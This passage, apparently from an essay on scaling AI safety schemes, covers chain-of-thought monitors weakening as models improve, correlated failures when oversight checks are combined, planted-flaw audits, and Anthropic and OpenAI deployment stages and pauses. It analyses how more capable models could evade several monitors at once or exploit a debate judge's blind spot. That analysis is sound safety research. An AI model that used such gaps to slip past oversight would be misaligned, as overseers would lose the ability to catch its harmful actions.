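The monitor may also become less reliable as models improve. The monitors that OpenAI announced in August for GPT-6 Astra read the model's chain of thought, but Lindsey reports that OpenAI found that reasoning less useful for monitoring than the previous model's. Developers need a trigger for stopping that still works at the capability level where they most need it.

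Pausing can also be harmful. A research run that stops early wastes some computing time, but a system that controls medical equipment could hurt someone by stopping. And each false alarm gives developers a reason to make the trigger less sensitive, much as they might loosen a quantilizer to improve its performance.

### Combining schemes

A second scheme can catch what the first one misses. Buhl and colleagues suggest in passing that several independent arguments might make a decent safety case even if each has flaws, but they don't test whether the flaws would be independent.

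Combining checks may add less protection than expected, because one unexpected gain in capability can defeat several of them at once. Suppose two checks each miss 1% of harmful actions by models below some level of capability and 90% of those by models above it. The developers think there is a 10% chance that their model is above that level. Each check then misses about 10% of harmful actions overall, so the developers might expect both to miss the same action 1% of the time. The real figure is about 8%, even if the checks are independent at any given level of capability, because both usually fail when the model is above the threshold.

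It would be better to add a check with the opposite weakness, even if it is much worse overall. Suppose the second check misses 90% of harmful actions below the level and only 1% above it. By itself it would miss 81% overall, but together the two checks miss only 0.9%. But the ranges where the checks work have to meet, because if the first stops working before the second starts, models in between can evade both.

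Real schemes often share a weakness. Reward modeling and debate both depend on human judgment, so a bias that leads people to prefer a wrong answer could affect both. Repeating one check has the same problem. A false paper with a 20% chance of passing each debate would have a 0.03% chance of passing five if the debates were independent, but a paper that exploits a blind spot in the judge may pass all five. Inspecting activations is more promising to combine with debate, since it can work without judging the AI's arguments, but it has its own problems with scale.

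Developers could measure how much two checks' failures overlap by planting flaws and counting how often both checks miss the same one. They would need to repeat this with more and less capable models, because checks that fail independently at one capability level may not do so at another. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, as may be true in audits for hidden aims.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI do now

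Both companies have begun to put steps between training a model and using it widely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He presents this as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version voluntarily and has delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks.

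A waiting period gives developers time to test a model before it shapes its successor, and it slows progress only a little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If companies waited 60 to 90 days after every improvement, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later. A 14-day wait would delay this by about two weeks. A six-week pause in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this delay. These are all median estimates with wide uncertainty.

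OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's precautions into three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff start using a model, and protection against misuse after release. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. This resembles retesting a scheme before each change in scale, except that the number of users and the model's access grow while the model itself may stay the same.

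In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Full safety cases are still an aspiration. OpenAI acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each level of capability brings new complexity. Evidence from one model may therefore not apply to the next.

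Outsiders have some role in checking this work. Anthropic has given outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Amodei wants the law to require this of every frontier company. He also wants governments to be able to block training or use that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports both ideas but expects disputes over judgment calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than wait for a model to cross a capability threshold. Such a limit doesn't require knowing exactly how capable a model is, which is the weak point of any plan based on a stated capability range.

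### Is it enough to be safe for the next model?

These precautions assume that people can keep replacing one limited scheme with another. People disagree about whether this can continue until AI is far more capable than humans.

Lifland wants to prevent the development of AIs that could threaten human existence until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. He expects this to take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on safety research, so he wants an early pause and an international agreement. Yudkowsky's omnipotence test is stricter, since it requires a design that stays safe however powerful the AI becomes. Under either standard, people have to do much of the safety work before the most dangerous systems exist. One reader of Garrabrant's post gave robustness to scale as a main reason for doing alignment research early.

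Amodei believes that careful choices can make the risks very small. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but agrees that companies need to slow down. Buhl and colleagues describe a technical version of this hope, in which an early system in a low-stakes setting could do essential alignment research, and the results could make later systems safe where errors are intolerable. The first scheme would then need to work only until a better one was ready. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly plan for the next several scales instead of all of them.

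This second position has a practical advantage, because developers can test a scheme on a model that exists, whereas a design for the limit might solve problems that real systems never have. But the handovers form a chain, like nested oversight, and a mistake in one model's alignment research could carry over into the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but regards even Anthropic's standards as badly inadequate for what is coming. Both sides can therefore accept success with current models and still disagree about what to do next.

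How useful an imperfect helper can be depends largely on whether people can recognize good alignment research. A helper that is only mostly reliable can still be very useful if flawed proposals fail experiments on small models, but a proposal whose flaw appears only in a much more capable model may pass every available test. Buhl and colleagues note that research taste and plans may be hard to defend step by step, which would make debate a poor check on some of the most important decisions.

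In a small example from Wen, Qiu and colleagues, one of the automated researchers' training methods worked well on small models but brought no measurable improvement on Claude Sonnet 4.0. The failure was easy to see because the larger model already existed and the team could test the method on it. If the method had been meant to control a model that nobody had built, the team would have had only the results from the small models.
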